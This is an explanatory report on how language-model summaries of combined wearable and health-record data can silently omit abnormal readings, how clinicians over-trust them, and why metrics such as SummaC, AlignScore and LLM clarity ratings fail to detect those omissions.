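# Silent failure and clinician over-trust in AI summaries of wearable and health-record data

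## What these summaries are, and what silent failure and over-trust mean

A combined summary is a short text that a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) writes from a patient's medical record and the readings of a wearable or home sensor. It is meant to save a clinician from reading through weeks of readings and years of notes before a visit. The summary can be fluent and well organized even when it omits an abnormal reading or presents a doubtful one as certain. Such an error is a silent failure if nothing in the text or on the screen reveals it. Over-trust means that the clinician relies on the summary more than its accuracy warrants. Patients are most at risk when both happen, because a clinician who catches an error can usually correct it.

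### The two sources

A smartwatch, ring or fitness tracker carries a few sensors, mainly a motion sensor and a light sensor that picks up the pulse through the skin. Much of what its app shows, such as sleep stages, is estimated by software from those signals. Readings arrive every few seconds or minutes, with gaps when the wearer takes the device off or wears it too loosely. Some devices also issue alerts, which miss many cases. Healthcare Brew's *Doctors want to use wearables data. Health, regulatory systems aren't ready* cites a research letter in the medical journal JAMA on the Apple Watch's hypertension feature, which the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. The feature flagged 41% of people with undiagnosed high blood pressure, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that the wearer's blood pressure is normal.

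Home devices such as blood pressure cuffs, scales and glucose meters each measure one thing, but they too produce far more readings than a clinic does. *How We Built Our GenAI Solution for Remote Patient Monitoring*, a post by Validic, a company that links such devices to hospital systems, gives the example of a patient with hypertension who sends in more than 60 readings in three months, compared with a single reading in the office.

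The medical record holds what clinicians and laboratories have entered. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, a help page for a tool that reads records in the hospital software Epic, lists clinical notes, medications, conditions, encounters and laboratory results. These entries are sparse compared with sensor data, many are prose, and some are out of date. For example, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns users who connect their records that a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it.

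### From readings to text

An invented patient illustrates the case for combining wearable and health-record data. She is 71, has heart failure and takes metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart. Her watch recorded a heart rate below 40 beats a minute on three nights this month. Her health record shows that her cardiologist doubled the dose two days before the first of those nights. Only someone with both sources can connect the slow heart rate to the dose change.

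Software turns the two sources into a paragraph in roughly six steps. It first collects the data, typically through the phone's health app for the watch and through the hospital's data interface for the record. Some data never arrive. OpenAI notes that what an app passes on through Apple Health varies, and that some proprietary scores may not transfer. The software then aligns the two sources in time, which is not trivial because a watch stamps each reading to the second while a note may carry only the date of a visit.

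The next step is to select the data. A month of heart rate at one value every five minutes is 8,640 numbers, and few developers would give the model all of them along with the notes. Instead, developers choose a period, compute averages, and drop what looks unimportant. An average heart rate of 68 for the month would be correct for this patient but would hide all three nights. The software then converts the remaining data into a form the model can take, such as a table, a few sentences of statistics or a graph, and the model generates the summary. A reading may therefore be lost before the model writes anything.

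The last step is display, which determines how easily a reader can check the text. Validic describes summaries that appear beside the raw measurements in the care team's existing record system. A summary on a patient's phone, or on a printout the patient brings, may come without any measurements.

### Why clinicians want them

Physicians already see a good deal of wearable data but have trouble fitting it into a visit. The best evidence is the American Medical Association's *AMA Multi-Country Study on Consumer Wearable Data in Clinical Practice* (2026), a survey of 2,222 physicians in the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, run with the medical news service Medscape from January to early March 2026. Only 3% said they never reviewed wearable data, and 77% of those in the United States and 74% of those elsewhere saw at least some advantage in it for patient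 care. Depending on the country, 21% to 37% took some clinical action at least weekly after reviewing it. Yet only 6% in the United States and 1% in France had made the data part of their clinical workflow, with the other four countries in between.

Lack of time explains part of that gap. Among primary care physicians, 14% thought it very or extremely feasible to review a patient's raw data during a routine visit, and 23% thought it not feasible at all. A neurologist in the United States told the association that the data must be ready before the appointment, because obtaining and interpreting them uses up the visit. A summary would help with this, but it would do much less for the other obstacles physicians named, including doubts about device accuracy, lack of evidence on outcomes, and legal liability, which 43% of American respondents found very or extremely concerning.

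The survey covered consumer devices, excluding prescription equipment, and asked only about the data themselves. It is therefore a reasonable inference, not a finding, that physicians want AI summaries of the data. The association recommends that device makers develop standardized one-page reports for clinicians. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Healthcare Brew that a tool is less valuable to him if it does not help "synthesize data that I can ultimately oversee". Overseeing the data is the difficult part, because a silent failure is an error that escapes oversight.

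### The products

Companies have combined wearable and health-record data mainly for patients. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space in ChatGPT where a small group of early users could connect medical records, Apple Health and other wellness apps. Claude for Healthcare followed within days, as Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026) reported. According to Anthropic, paying subscribers in the United States can connect their health records, laboratory results, and Apple Health or its Android counterpart, and Claude can then summarize their medical history and look for patterns across their fitness and health metrics.

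Microsoft joined in March with a service that draws on more than 50 wearable devices and on records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and provider organizations, and turns them into "a coherent story" (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing Copilot Health*). Patients want a coherent story, but errors in one are hard to see because a story with a reading missing can be just as coherent. In May, Google introduced an app that holds both wearable data and medical records, and promised that users would soon be able to share their data with doctors (*A new era for your health and wellness*, 2026). OpenAI began opening its own service to adult users across the United States on 23 July. The most recent entrant is the smart-ring maker Ultrahuman, which added medical records to its ring data in September (Pennic, 2026, *Ultrahuman Partners with HealthEx to Integrate Clinical Health Records*).

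OpenAI and Microsoft say their services are not meant for diagnosis, and OpenAI advises users to check important details against the original source. The summaries still reach professionals. For example, one early user told OpenAI that he had ChatGPT write summaries of his history to share with a physical therapist.

Tools for clinicians have tended to summarize one source at a time. According to Diario TI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare se integra con Epic para analizar historiales médicos*, OpenAI connected its product for healthcare organizations to Epic on 1 September 2026. A clinician can ask what has changed since the last visit, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT connects health records and healthcare sources* describes an answer that summarizes the chart and points to the supporting entries. The help page does not list wearable readings among the contents. Validic (2026) instead offers AI summaries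 of device readings to clinicians who work in Epic. Validic's *Personal Health Data Finally Simplified* (2025) describes an earlier product that comes closer to a combined summary, because it lets a health system merge its own contextual data with readings from wearables and medical devices.

The companies have published little about how often these summaries are wrong. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare* reports that, according to OpenAI, physicians rated 99.1% of responses as safe, based on 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses. In a separate test with five data sources, more than 93% of responses were rated "good" or better for accuracy, according to Diario TI, which adds that the announcement lacks a full protocol and a detailed breakdown of errors. Without that breakdown, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the "safe" responses omitted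 an abnormal result.

### Kinds of error, and kinds of reliance

An *omission* is clinically relevant information that is in the source but missing from the summary. The summary for the woman with heart failure would contain an omission if it covered her steps, sleep and weight but left out the three slow nights.

A *commission error* is a statement that the source contradicts or does not support, such as a claim that her cardiologist halved the dose. An invented detail, such as a fainting spell that appears in neither source, is usually called a hallucination. Unwarranted certainty is also a commission error. If the watch had poor contact with her skin on those nights, the low values may be artifacts, and the data would not support a flat statement that her heart rate fell to 38.

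The two categories can overlap. "Her heart rate was stable this month" leaves out the three nights and is also false, so researchers who count errors have to decide how to classify it. They also have to decide what counts as the source. If the watch never sent the data from those three nights to the software, the summary is faithful to everything the model received but still incomplete about the patient.

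A *silent failure* is an error of either kind that nothing in the text or the interface reveals. For example, the cardiologist sees the paragraph on steps and sleep, with no gap or warning to indicate that heart-rate data is missing. If the screen showed a notice that the night readings had failed to load, the omission would remain, but the failure would no longer be silent.

*Over-trust* is relying on a summary more than its accuracy warrants, as when the cardiologist reads that paragraph and renews the doubled dose. A clinician who relies heavily on a summary accurate enough to justify it is not over-trusting, so a questionnaire about trust cannot establish over-trust unless we also know what was wrong with the summary.

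*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking it and using one's own judgment. For example, a cardiologist who used to open the heart-rate graph after every dose change may stop once a summary appears on the screen. Automation bias is one of several causes of over-trust. A clinician with four minutes left and no access to the raw readings may rely on a bad summary without particularly trusting automated output.

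### Why an omission is harder to notice

A false statement gives the reader something specific to check. If a cardiologist reads in a summary that a dose was halved, she can open the medication list and find in one lookup that it was doubled. She may even remember the change and catch the error without looking.

An omission leaves no text to check. To find it, the cardiologist would have to go through the readings and the record, pick out what matters, and check whether each item appears in the summary, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her. A gap is not a warning sign in itself, because a good summary leaves out nearly everything. Only a reader who already knows about the three nights can tell that omitting them was a mistake. Links to the source help mainly with commission errors, because each link is attached to a sentence and a missing finding has none. Automated checkers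 that work through the summary's sentences miss omissions for the same reason.

### Three separate questions

Researchers use different methods to test whether a summary is right, whether its reader notices when it is wrong, and whether the error changes a decision. To check accuracy, they compare summaries with their sources and count the errors, or measure event recall, which is the share of clinically significant events that a summary mentions. To learn whether readers notice errors, they plant known errors in a text and see who finds them. To measure the effect on decisions, they randomly assign clinicians to receive correct or faulty output and compare what the two groups decide.

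A good result on one question does not settle the others. If 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error and clinicians notice 30 of them, they miss the other 20, and perhaps 5 of those lead to a different treatment. A model with half as many errors would be no safer if clinicians had grown used to its being right and noticed only 5 of the 25, because they would still miss 20. One also cannot simply multiply rates from separate studies, because the errors differ. For example, a wrong drug name planted by a researcher may be much easier to spot than an omission the model makes itself.

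Measuring how well clinicians notice errors in summaries takes two numbers, a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Suppose a physician reads ten summaries, four with a planted error and six without, and flags three of the faulty ones and two of the error-free ones. Her detection rate, the share of faulty summaries she flags, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of error-free summaries she flags, is 2 out of 6, or 33%. A detection rate means little on its own, because a reader who flagged all ten summaries would score 100% without distinguishing the faulty ones from the rest.

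The false-alarm rate matters more when errors are rare. If 40 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, the same two rates mean that the physician catches 30 of the 40 and wrongly flags 320 of the 960 sound ones. Only about one flag in twelve is correct, and few people would keep checking for long when most of their flags are wrong.

Few such tests have used combined summaries. Most of the evidence comes from similar texts: summaries of hospital charts with no sensor data, summaries of sensor readings with little or no medical history, and AI advice on written cases. How well each result applies to combined summaries depends on what the text contained. A study of chart summaries is a fair guide to the part of a combined summary that comes from the record, but a poor guide to what a model does with 8,640 heart-rate values.

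## Prototypes that combine wearable readings with the medical record

Two research designs show how software might produce a combined summary and where errors could enter it. One is a proposal that its authors did not build. The other is a working editor, in which three physicians reviewed 24 drafts. Neither has been tested to see whether a clinician would notice a missing or misleading reading, which is the most important test for silent failure.

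### A proposal for answering clinicians' questions

*Mitigating Clinician Information Overload* (Shetgaonkar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on using language models to read the medical record and home-monitoring data together. All six authors work at Google. The record supplies clinical notes, laboratory results and imaging reports. Home monitoring supplies readings of movement, pulse, heart rhythm and glucose, along with diaries and surveys that the patient fills in. Software first has to convert these data into common formats, because hospitals code the same diagnosis differently and devices may not share a standard.

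A clinician then types a question, such as how a patient's blood pressure has changed since her last admission. The model picks out the key terms, and a search component looks for matching entries in a database of preprocessed readings and records. The model uses the question and the search results to write an answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to base the answer on the patient's own data instead of the model's general knowledge. The clinician sees the answer in a chat window, ideally with references to the data behind it.

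The search can also lose information. A question about heart rate may retrieve heart-rate figures but not the medication list.

Shetgaonkar and colleagues note that flat batteries and lost connections interrupt the data, and they propose that generative AI could fill in the missing values. This would make errors harder to see. Unless the software labels a filled-in heart rate, it looks the same as a measured one, and the reader can't tell if the watch went unworn for a week.

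The authors did not test a system. They call for studies that compare a system's output with expert judgment and patient outcomes, and they also list automatic scores such as ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. ROUGE detects omissions poorly, because a long summary that lacked one sentence about a slow heart rate would lose very little of its score.

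### An editor for reports to patients

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a system that drafts a report on how well someone with a chronic disease is keeping to treatment. A physician edits and approves the draft before it goes to the patient. The physician is legally responsible for the report as its author, so she has more reason to check it than a doctor skimming a summary before a visit.

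For each reporting period, the software gathers the medication list and refills, basic trends from the patient's devices, and a short dialogue with the patient. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, turns these into a draft with a fixed order of sections. Under each topic, the draft covers what happened, why it matters and what to do next. When data are missing, it is supposed to state the gap instead of guessing. The model's settings are fixed to make its output reproducible, but one of them is a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some chance in the choice of words. Two drafts from the same patient's data can therefore differ, and one could mention a gap that the other omits.

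Besides drafting, the software labels each case urgent, attention or stable. The model makes a first estimate, and simple rules can then raise or adjust it. If a patient has missed a monitoring task required for their disease, such as daily blood pressure checks in hypertension, the case becomes urgent regardless of the model's estimate or the other rules.

All of this appears on one page, with charts beside the sentences they explain. The physician can correct a sentence in place, confirm the medications with a checkbox, choose a follow-up interval and approve the report.

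In the pilot, three physicians reviewed 24 reports, of which 14 were urgent, 8 needed attention and 2 were stable. They scored each report from 1 to 10 on 12 questions, where 5 meant as good as the reports they write by hand, and the average was 4.86. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and raised one minor concern but no safety-critical issues. The design was expected to cut the work from about 15 minutes a report to about 5, but the physicians rated time saved at 4.79, which does not differ significantly from manual practice. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to accountability, since a physician who must answer for a report checks all of it, however good the draft is.

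That explanation is plausible and, if correct, reassuring about over-trust in this setting. The safety result is weaker than it looks, because only the physicians checked for errors, and any error they missed would not have been counted. Zhang and colleagues do not report planting errors or independently comparing the drafts with the source data. The statistics also imply that each physician read eight reports, so no second reader could catch what the first one missed.

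### Where errors enter

Some errors start in the wearable sensor. *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) cites a 2020 study of consumer heart-rate sensors as evidence that movement adds noise to the reading. For *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare*, Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 102 people, including 21 developers of sensing technology. The developers worried about sensor errors more than patients or clinicians did. They said that differences in hardware and in how people use it make it hard to tell a real change in the body from a sensor error. Researchers have proposed signal-quality scores to help make this distinction, according to *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026), a study of summaries for dementia care that measures how often models omit abnormal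 events. A quality score protects the reader only if the summary includes it, and a sentence such as "heart rate fell to 46" normally leaves it out.

Missing days are common even when researchers are trying to collect data around the clock. *Towards Objective Estimation of Physical Functioning Status in Breast-Cancer Patients* (2026) describes substantial gaps in smartwatch data, some of them caused by faults between the watch and its app. The researchers therefore counted a patient's data for a clinic visit only if the two months around it contained at least one complete week of valid readings. They acknowledge that patients with fuller data may differ from the rest. Similarly, the data behind a single patient's summary can be unrepresentative, because people may leave a watch off on the days when they feel ill. A minimum-data rule does not fix this, since the complete week can fall entirely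 before the illness.

A metric's name may also obscure how a company calculates it. Chakraborty points out that Fitbit's stress score, Apple's "Cardio Fitness" and Whoop's "Strain" all come from complex processing that the makers do not document. Without documentation, nobody can confirm that two companies' figures are comparable. For example, one watch might report resting heart rate as the lowest value during sleep, and another as the average while the wearer sits still. If a patient switched watches mid-month, their resting heart rate would seem to change, and the summary would describe a trend caused by the switch.

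Software that combines the two sources can mismatch their dates. If it compares a month of readings with today's medication list, it will match all 30 days to a dose that the patient has taken for only ten. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes how AnsibleHealth, a remote-monitoring company, guarded against a related error in its triage software. In the company's evaluation, every data request included the time of the reading under review, so the model received only data that existed at that moment. The software assigned urgency levels to blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from home devices, so the study is evidence that such alignment is feasible, not that summaries are accurate.

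Correct alignment still depends on the dates in the record, some of which may be wrong. *One note in three* (2026), an examination of visit notes written by three AI products, warns that clinicians easily miss an invented date because it makes the note look careful. It also advises them to check for plans recorded as if they had already happened. For example, a note might record a dose increase on the day the doctor only suggested it. Software would then look for the drug's effect before the patient had started the higher dose.

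Averaging removes detail that a clinician may need. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) criticizes two earlier systems, Health-LLM and PH-LLM, for giving the model a fixed set of statistics whatever the user asks. Its own system lets the model choose among 29 tools and calculate what a question requires. That system scored more than 25 percentage points above other approaches on a test of 1,862 questions about heart rhythm, activity and stress. The gain may not carry over to summaries, because they don't respond to a specific question. The software would have to compare readings from before and after a dose change, for example, without being asked to.

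Some systems replace the readings with text even earlier. In *VitalDiagnosis*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which a small model turns raw signals into short narratives that supply the initial context for every later step. A reading that the small model leaves out may be lost to later steps. The authors report no evaluation but say that pilot studies with medical institutions are under way.

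Finally, a reading can be accurate and correctly dated but lack the context that would explain it. Kim and colleagues list missing medication context as one reason earlier trials of home monitoring in heart failure did not help patients. Their software retrieved the medication list, with doses, for all 500 readings in the main evaluation. That may not be enough, because a current list can show a dose of 100 mg without showing that it was 50 mg last week. Other explanations are in neither the wearable data nor the record. For example, Chakraborty observes that a watch cannot register that its wearer has just climbed the stairs. VitalDiagnosis is designed to collect such facts through a few questions to the patient whenever a reading looks abnormal.

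### A constructed example

The following case is constructed, and its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A patient takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. On day 20 of a 30-day period her doctor raises the dose. She wore her watch on 12 days before the change, with a mean resting heart rate of 68 beats a minute, and on 4 days after it, with a mean of 46. The mean over all 16 days is

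(12 × 68 + 4 × 46) ÷ 16 = 1,000 ÷ 16 = 62.5.

The software rounds down, and the summary reads, "Average resting heart rate 62, beta-blocker continued." Both statements are true, but the summary omits that her resting heart rate fell by 22 beats a minute after the dose change, which is probably the most important fact in the month's data.

The missing days help to hide it by raising the monthly average, because a larger share of the slow days was missing. If we count day 20 as the first day on the new dose, the watch covered 12 of the 19 days before the change but only 4 of the 11 days from then on. If she had worn it every day and the average in each period had been the same, the monthly mean would have been 59.9.

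Whether a check catches the problem depends on what it compares.

| Check | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the average | 62 in the text, 62.5 in the data | Passes |
| Look up the drug | "Continued" against the current medication list | Passes |
| Apply a lower limit of 50 to the monthly average | 62.5 against 50 | Passes |
| Count days worn in the month | 16 of 30 | Shows a gap, but not the slow heart rate |
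| Count days worn since the dose change | 4 of 11 | Shows that data on the new dose are thin |
| Apply a lower limit of 50 to each day | At least one day at 46 or below | Raises an alarm |
| Compare the periods before and after the dose change | 68 against 46 | Exposes the fall |

The summary passes checks that start from its statements and test whether the data support them. An automated entailment test, which judges whether a source text supports a given statement, is one such check and would accept both halves of the sentence. Fact enumeration lists the facts in the source and looks for each one in the summary. It would find that the dose increase is missing, but it would find the slow heart rate only if someone had first calculated the two averages, because neither source contains "46 after the dose change".

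Software can make that comparison automatically. In *MIND*, Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard for mental health clinicians that combines phone and wearable data with survey scores, session transcripts and clinical notes. One of its analyses uses a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of values, to look for changes since the patient's last visit. Their study did not use heart rate, but the same test would work on the constructed case. If the last visit was on day 20 and all four later values were lower than all twelve earlier ones, the probability of such a complete separation by chance would be 2 in 1,820, or about 0.001.

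The comparison fails if the dividing line is in the wrong place. If the doctor had raised the dose by telephone two weeks after the visit, readings on the old and new doses would both fall in the period "since the last visit" and would again be averaged together. The comparison can also fail if there is too little data. With a single day of readings on the new dose, the smallest probability the test could produce is 2 in 13, or about 0.15, which is not significant by the usual standard. When MIND has other significant results for a clinical question, its rules leave the non-significant ones out of the answer. A separate exploratory step might still pick up the low value, but it is not guaranteed to.

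MIND also fills gaps with a straight line for some of its analyses, including the search for outliers. If our patient's last reading before the dose change was 68 on day 16 and the next was 46 on day 24, the line between them would fall by 2.75 beats per minute each day. It would reach 59.75 on day 19, before she had taken any of the higher dose, so the decline would seem to have begun without it.

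### Whether gap notices and charts make the failure visible

A gap notice would improve the summary of the constructed case, but how much depends on its wording. "Watch data on 16 of 30 days" would show the doctor that the average is incomplete, but many doctors would reasonably consider 16 days enough. "Watch data on 4 of the 11 days since the dose increase" would prompt her to check the readings. The software could write the second notice only if it could identify the dose change as relevant, and in that case it could simply report the two averages. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how their software determines what counts as a gap. Their urgency rule covers monitoring tasks that a disease requires, so it would apply to this patient only if somebody had made wearing the watch one of those tasks.

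If most patients have gaps in their data, most summaries will carry a gap notice, and readers will probably learn to skip it. Kim and colleagues argue similarly about alarms, saying that software that marks half of all readings as urgent recreates the flood of data that overwhelmed clinicians in earlier trials. A gap notice also doesn't help when a reading is present but wrong.

A chart of daily values, ideally with the dose change marked, would reveal more in this case, because 12 points near 68 and 4 near 46 are hard to overlook. A chart of monthly averages would have the same fault as the sentence. The chart's position also matters. Zhang and colleagues place each chart next to its text in fixed sections, so a heart-rate section could show the fall even if the text beside the chart left it out. In MIND, the reader has to press a button to open the chart behind a statement, and the software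 writes statements only about the patterns it has selected.

The five mental health experts who helped to design MIND preferred text. They found the early versions with many charts overwhelming, and asked for links to the raw data so that they could verify what the AI had written. Another possible reason not to rely on charts is that many clinicians have difficulty interpreting graphs critically, according to *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), a study with 16 healthcare professionals in cardiac care.

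Clinicians have tried both designs, but the trials do not show whether links and charts help them find errors. In Zhang and colleagues' pilot, physicians rated the charts' information value 4.96 and the ease of finding information 5.08, both close to the baseline of 5. No physician worked without the charts, so the pilot has no comparison for these ratings.

In a larger study by Zou and colleagues, 16 licensed mental health clinicians each reviewed two simulated patients for six minutes, one with MIND and one with a plainer dashboard that kept each type of data in its own tab. On a 7-point scale, they rated MIND higher for revealing hidden insights (5.75 against 3.93) and supporting decisions (5.68 against 4.62), but rated the two almost identically for trustworthiness (5.93 and 5.87). Both dashboards had charts, so the study compared two layouts and cannot isolate the effect of linking text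 to data. Two experts had approved the generated content in advance, and the researchers did not grade the clinicians' reviews.

The interviews are more informative about over-trust. Four clinicians said that being able to open the underlying data strengthened their confidence, and one said that as long as she could check it herself, "I'll generally trust the AI". That is sensible if she does check. Zou and colleagues report that most participants did look at the raw data, but that some were inclined to over-trust the system after a few good results. One said, "I trust AI fully". Being able to open the data could therefore lead clinicians to trust the AI more even when they don't check it.

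Studies of other systems suggest that this risk is real. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes clinicians who unconditionally trusted a computer model of patients, even though it came with an interface for visual analysis. The research team knew that some of the model's predictions were wrong. The paper gives no counts for this observation, and the model did not generate text. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which physicians judged written dermatology cases with advice from a language model. The paper warns that apparent evidence, such as a citation, can influence how much physicians rely on advice, whether or not the evidence is valid. A chart beside a sentence could have the same effect on a reader who only glances at it.

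Researchers could test this directly by giving clinicians a set of combined summaries, some of them sound and some hiding a change like the fall from 68 to 46. They would randomly vary whether the chart appears beside the text, behind a button or not at all. The detection and false-alarm rates in each group would show whether the chart helps clinicians find the error or only makes them more confident in the summary.

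## Home-monitoring summaries for dementia that leave out abnormal readings

In March 2026, Aditya Shukla, Yining Yuan and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology measured how often language models leave abnormal readings out of a summary. They had five models write daily summaries for people with dementia who had sensors in their homes, and compared each summary with a list of that day's abnormal readings. They report in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* that even the best method missed more than half of these readings. The models were given sensor data but no medical records, so the results apply only to the sensor part of a combined summary.

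### The data

The readings come from the Technology Integrated Health Management project (TIHM), which worked with a National Health Service trust in southern England. *TIHM* (Palermo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes 56 people over 70 who took part for about 50 days each, or 2,803 days in all. Motion and door sensors recorded movement around the home to the second. A mat under the mattress logged sleep stage, breathing and heart rate every minute, though only 17 participants have sleep data. Participants took their own blood pressure and pulse about once a day, and some skipped days.

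Some of these data are easy to misread. Of the 56 participants, 41 lived with a partner. *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection* (2026), a later study of the same data, points out that the motion sensors can't tell who moved. A summary that places a woman in the kitchen at 3 a.m. may be describing her husband's movements. On 14 June 2019 a server failure caused a sharp drop in recorded movement, which a model could report as a quiet day.

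Shukla and colleagues treated one person's readings for one day as the unit to summarize. They set aside 100 such days for testing and kept the rest for developing their prompts. A model received each day in one of three forms:

- **Raw numbers.** The model got the time-stamped readings as text and had to do all the arithmetic itself.
- **Statistics.** Software first calculated the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each measurement, and added markers for abnormal values.
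- **Plots.** The model got a chart of each vital sign with the normal limits drawn on it.

Four fairly small open models, two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemma models, wrote summaries from the raw numbers and from the statistics. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, wrote them from the plots.

### Counting what is missing

To count omissions, the researchers listed what each summary should contain, using fixed rules instead of asking clinicians. The normal ranges were 50 to 90 beats a minute for heart rate, 90 to 140 mmHg for systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures in a reading), 60 to 90 mmHg for diastolic pressure, and 35.0 to 37.5 °C for temperature. A vital sign outside its range counted as an abnormal event, and if it stayed outside for at least 30 minutes, it also counted as a duration event.

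A summary received credit for an event only if it contained the name of the vital sign together with an explicit sign of abnormality, such as "high blood pressure" or "outside normal range". The two main measures are

event recall = abnormal events the summary mentions ÷ abnormal events in the data

measurement coverage = recorded measurements the summary mentions ÷ all recorded measurements

A constructed example shows how much event recall and coverage can differ. In one day, a patient has four recorded measurements, all too high: systolic pressure 158, diastolic pressure 96, heart rate 94 and temperature 37.9 °C. The summary reads, "Systolic blood pressure was abnormally high at 158. Diastolic pressure, heart rate and temperature were also recorded." It reports only one of the four abnormal events as abnormal, so event recall is 1 ÷ 4 = 25%, but it mentions all four measurements, so coverage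 is 4 ÷ 4 = 100%.

Coverage would still be 100% if the second sentence described the other three readings as normal. This happened on one of the real days, when the patient's systolic pressure was 177. The model wrote, "Blood pressure remained within normal limits," which is both an omission and a commission error.

### The results

Shukla and colleagues also gave each summary three conventional scores. The score from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) and the later AlignScore both estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary's statements agree with its source. For the third, the language model GPT-4o-mini rated each summary's clarity from 1 to 5.

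| Input | Model | Event recall | Duration recall | Coverage | SummaC | AlignScore | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 46.4% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 3.27 |
| Raw numbers | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 41.4% | 0.57 | 0.31 | 4.00 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 0% | 31.5% | 0.28 | 0.39 | 1.70 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma 3 27B | 2.1% | 0% | 15.6% | 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
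| Statistics | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 0% | 99.3% | 0.44 | 0.23 | 3.38 |
| Statistics | Llama 3 8B | 33.3% | 40% | 94.2% | 0.64 | 0.28 | 4.00 |
| Statistics | Gemma 3 12B | 27.1% | 20% | 56.6% | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Statistics | Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 60% | 15.6% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 1.79 |
| Plots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.38 | 0.16 | 2.71 |

When given raw numbers, three of the four models scored zero on recall of abnormal events. Recall rose to between 18.8% and 36.7% with statistics, and to 45.7% with plots. The result with statistics is the most worrying, because the models left out about two-thirds or more of the abnormal values even though the software had already marked them in the input.

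Coverage was a poor indicator of recall. When given statistics, Llama 3.2 3B mentioned nearly every measurement but reported fewer than one in five abnormal events, much like the constructed summary. Gemma 3 27B had the highest recall of the text-based models but the lowest coverage. Its coverage and SummaC score are each the same for both inputs, which may be a coincidence or an error in the table.

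The conventional scores also failed to reflect these omissions. Llama 3 8B had the highest clarity rating in the study, 4.00, both when it reported none of the abnormal events and when it reported a third of them. When the four text-based models received statistics, their recall rose by 19 to 35 points, but AlignScore did not rise for any of them. Gemini had the highest recall of abnormal readings but the lowest AlignScore, so anyone who used AlignScore to choose a summarizer for these patients would have rejected it.

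### Why the conventional scores miss omissions

For each sentence in a summary, SummaC uses a model to estimate how strongly every sentence in the source supports it. The simpler of SummaC's two versions keeps only the highest estimate for each summary sentence, then averages them. In an example from Laban and colleagues, a three-sentence summary has highest estimates of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Deleting the third sentence raises the score to 0.985.

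Deleting the third sentence improved the summary in that example, because the source did not support it. But deleting a true sentence can also raise the score. Suppose the two sentences about our constructed patient scored 0.95 and 0.90, for an average of 0.925. If the model added three correct sentences about her diastolic pressure, heart rate and temperature, and the checker scored each one 0.80, the average would fall to 0.85 even though the summary was more complete. The calculation never checks whether the readings in the source appear in the summary.

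AlignScore has the same limitation. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) explains that AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), finds the chunk that best supports each sentence of the summary, and averages the results. Wang and colleagues also found that AlignScore handles numbers badly. When a source said some mountains were "about 2,000 ft" high, AlignScore gave a matching sentence 0.98. When they removed the comma from "2,000" in that sentence, the score fell to 0.02.

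This fragility may partly explain Gemini's low scores, because its summaries had to include a value for every abnormal vital sign. The scores may also be low because the source was a table, and such checkers learn mainly from prose. The prompt for the plots may have lowered them too, because it required the sentence "No data available for activity/sleep from this image" whenever the chart showed neither. The source would not support that sentence on days when the sensors recorded sleep. The researchers did not test these explanations.

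Both scores rely on entailment tests or similar checks, which researchers have also tried on wearable summaries about menstrual health. The clarity rating covered coherence, readability and professional tone, and a summary can have all three without mentioning a single abnormal reading. LLM judges can miss omissions even when their task is to check the content of clinical notes, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

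Shukla and colleagues criticize text-similarity scores such as ROUGE on the same grounds, but they report no results for them. *Focus On Facts* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a summary of a news article about a footballer. The summary was accurate but left out some details, and human experts gave it full marks for consistency. An ordinary similarity model scored it 0.91, while a model trained to be strict about facts scored it 0.45 because of the missing details. The first model barely penalizes omissions, the second penalizes even harmless ones, and neither has any information about which details matter.

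Summaries of medical records have the same gap. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) used a language model to summarize mental health records, and all 52 summaries received the top band for faithfulness. A separate count found that the summaries contained only 52% of the medical concepts in the source. Many of the missing concepts may have been unimportant, but the faithfulness score could not have shown that an important one was missing.

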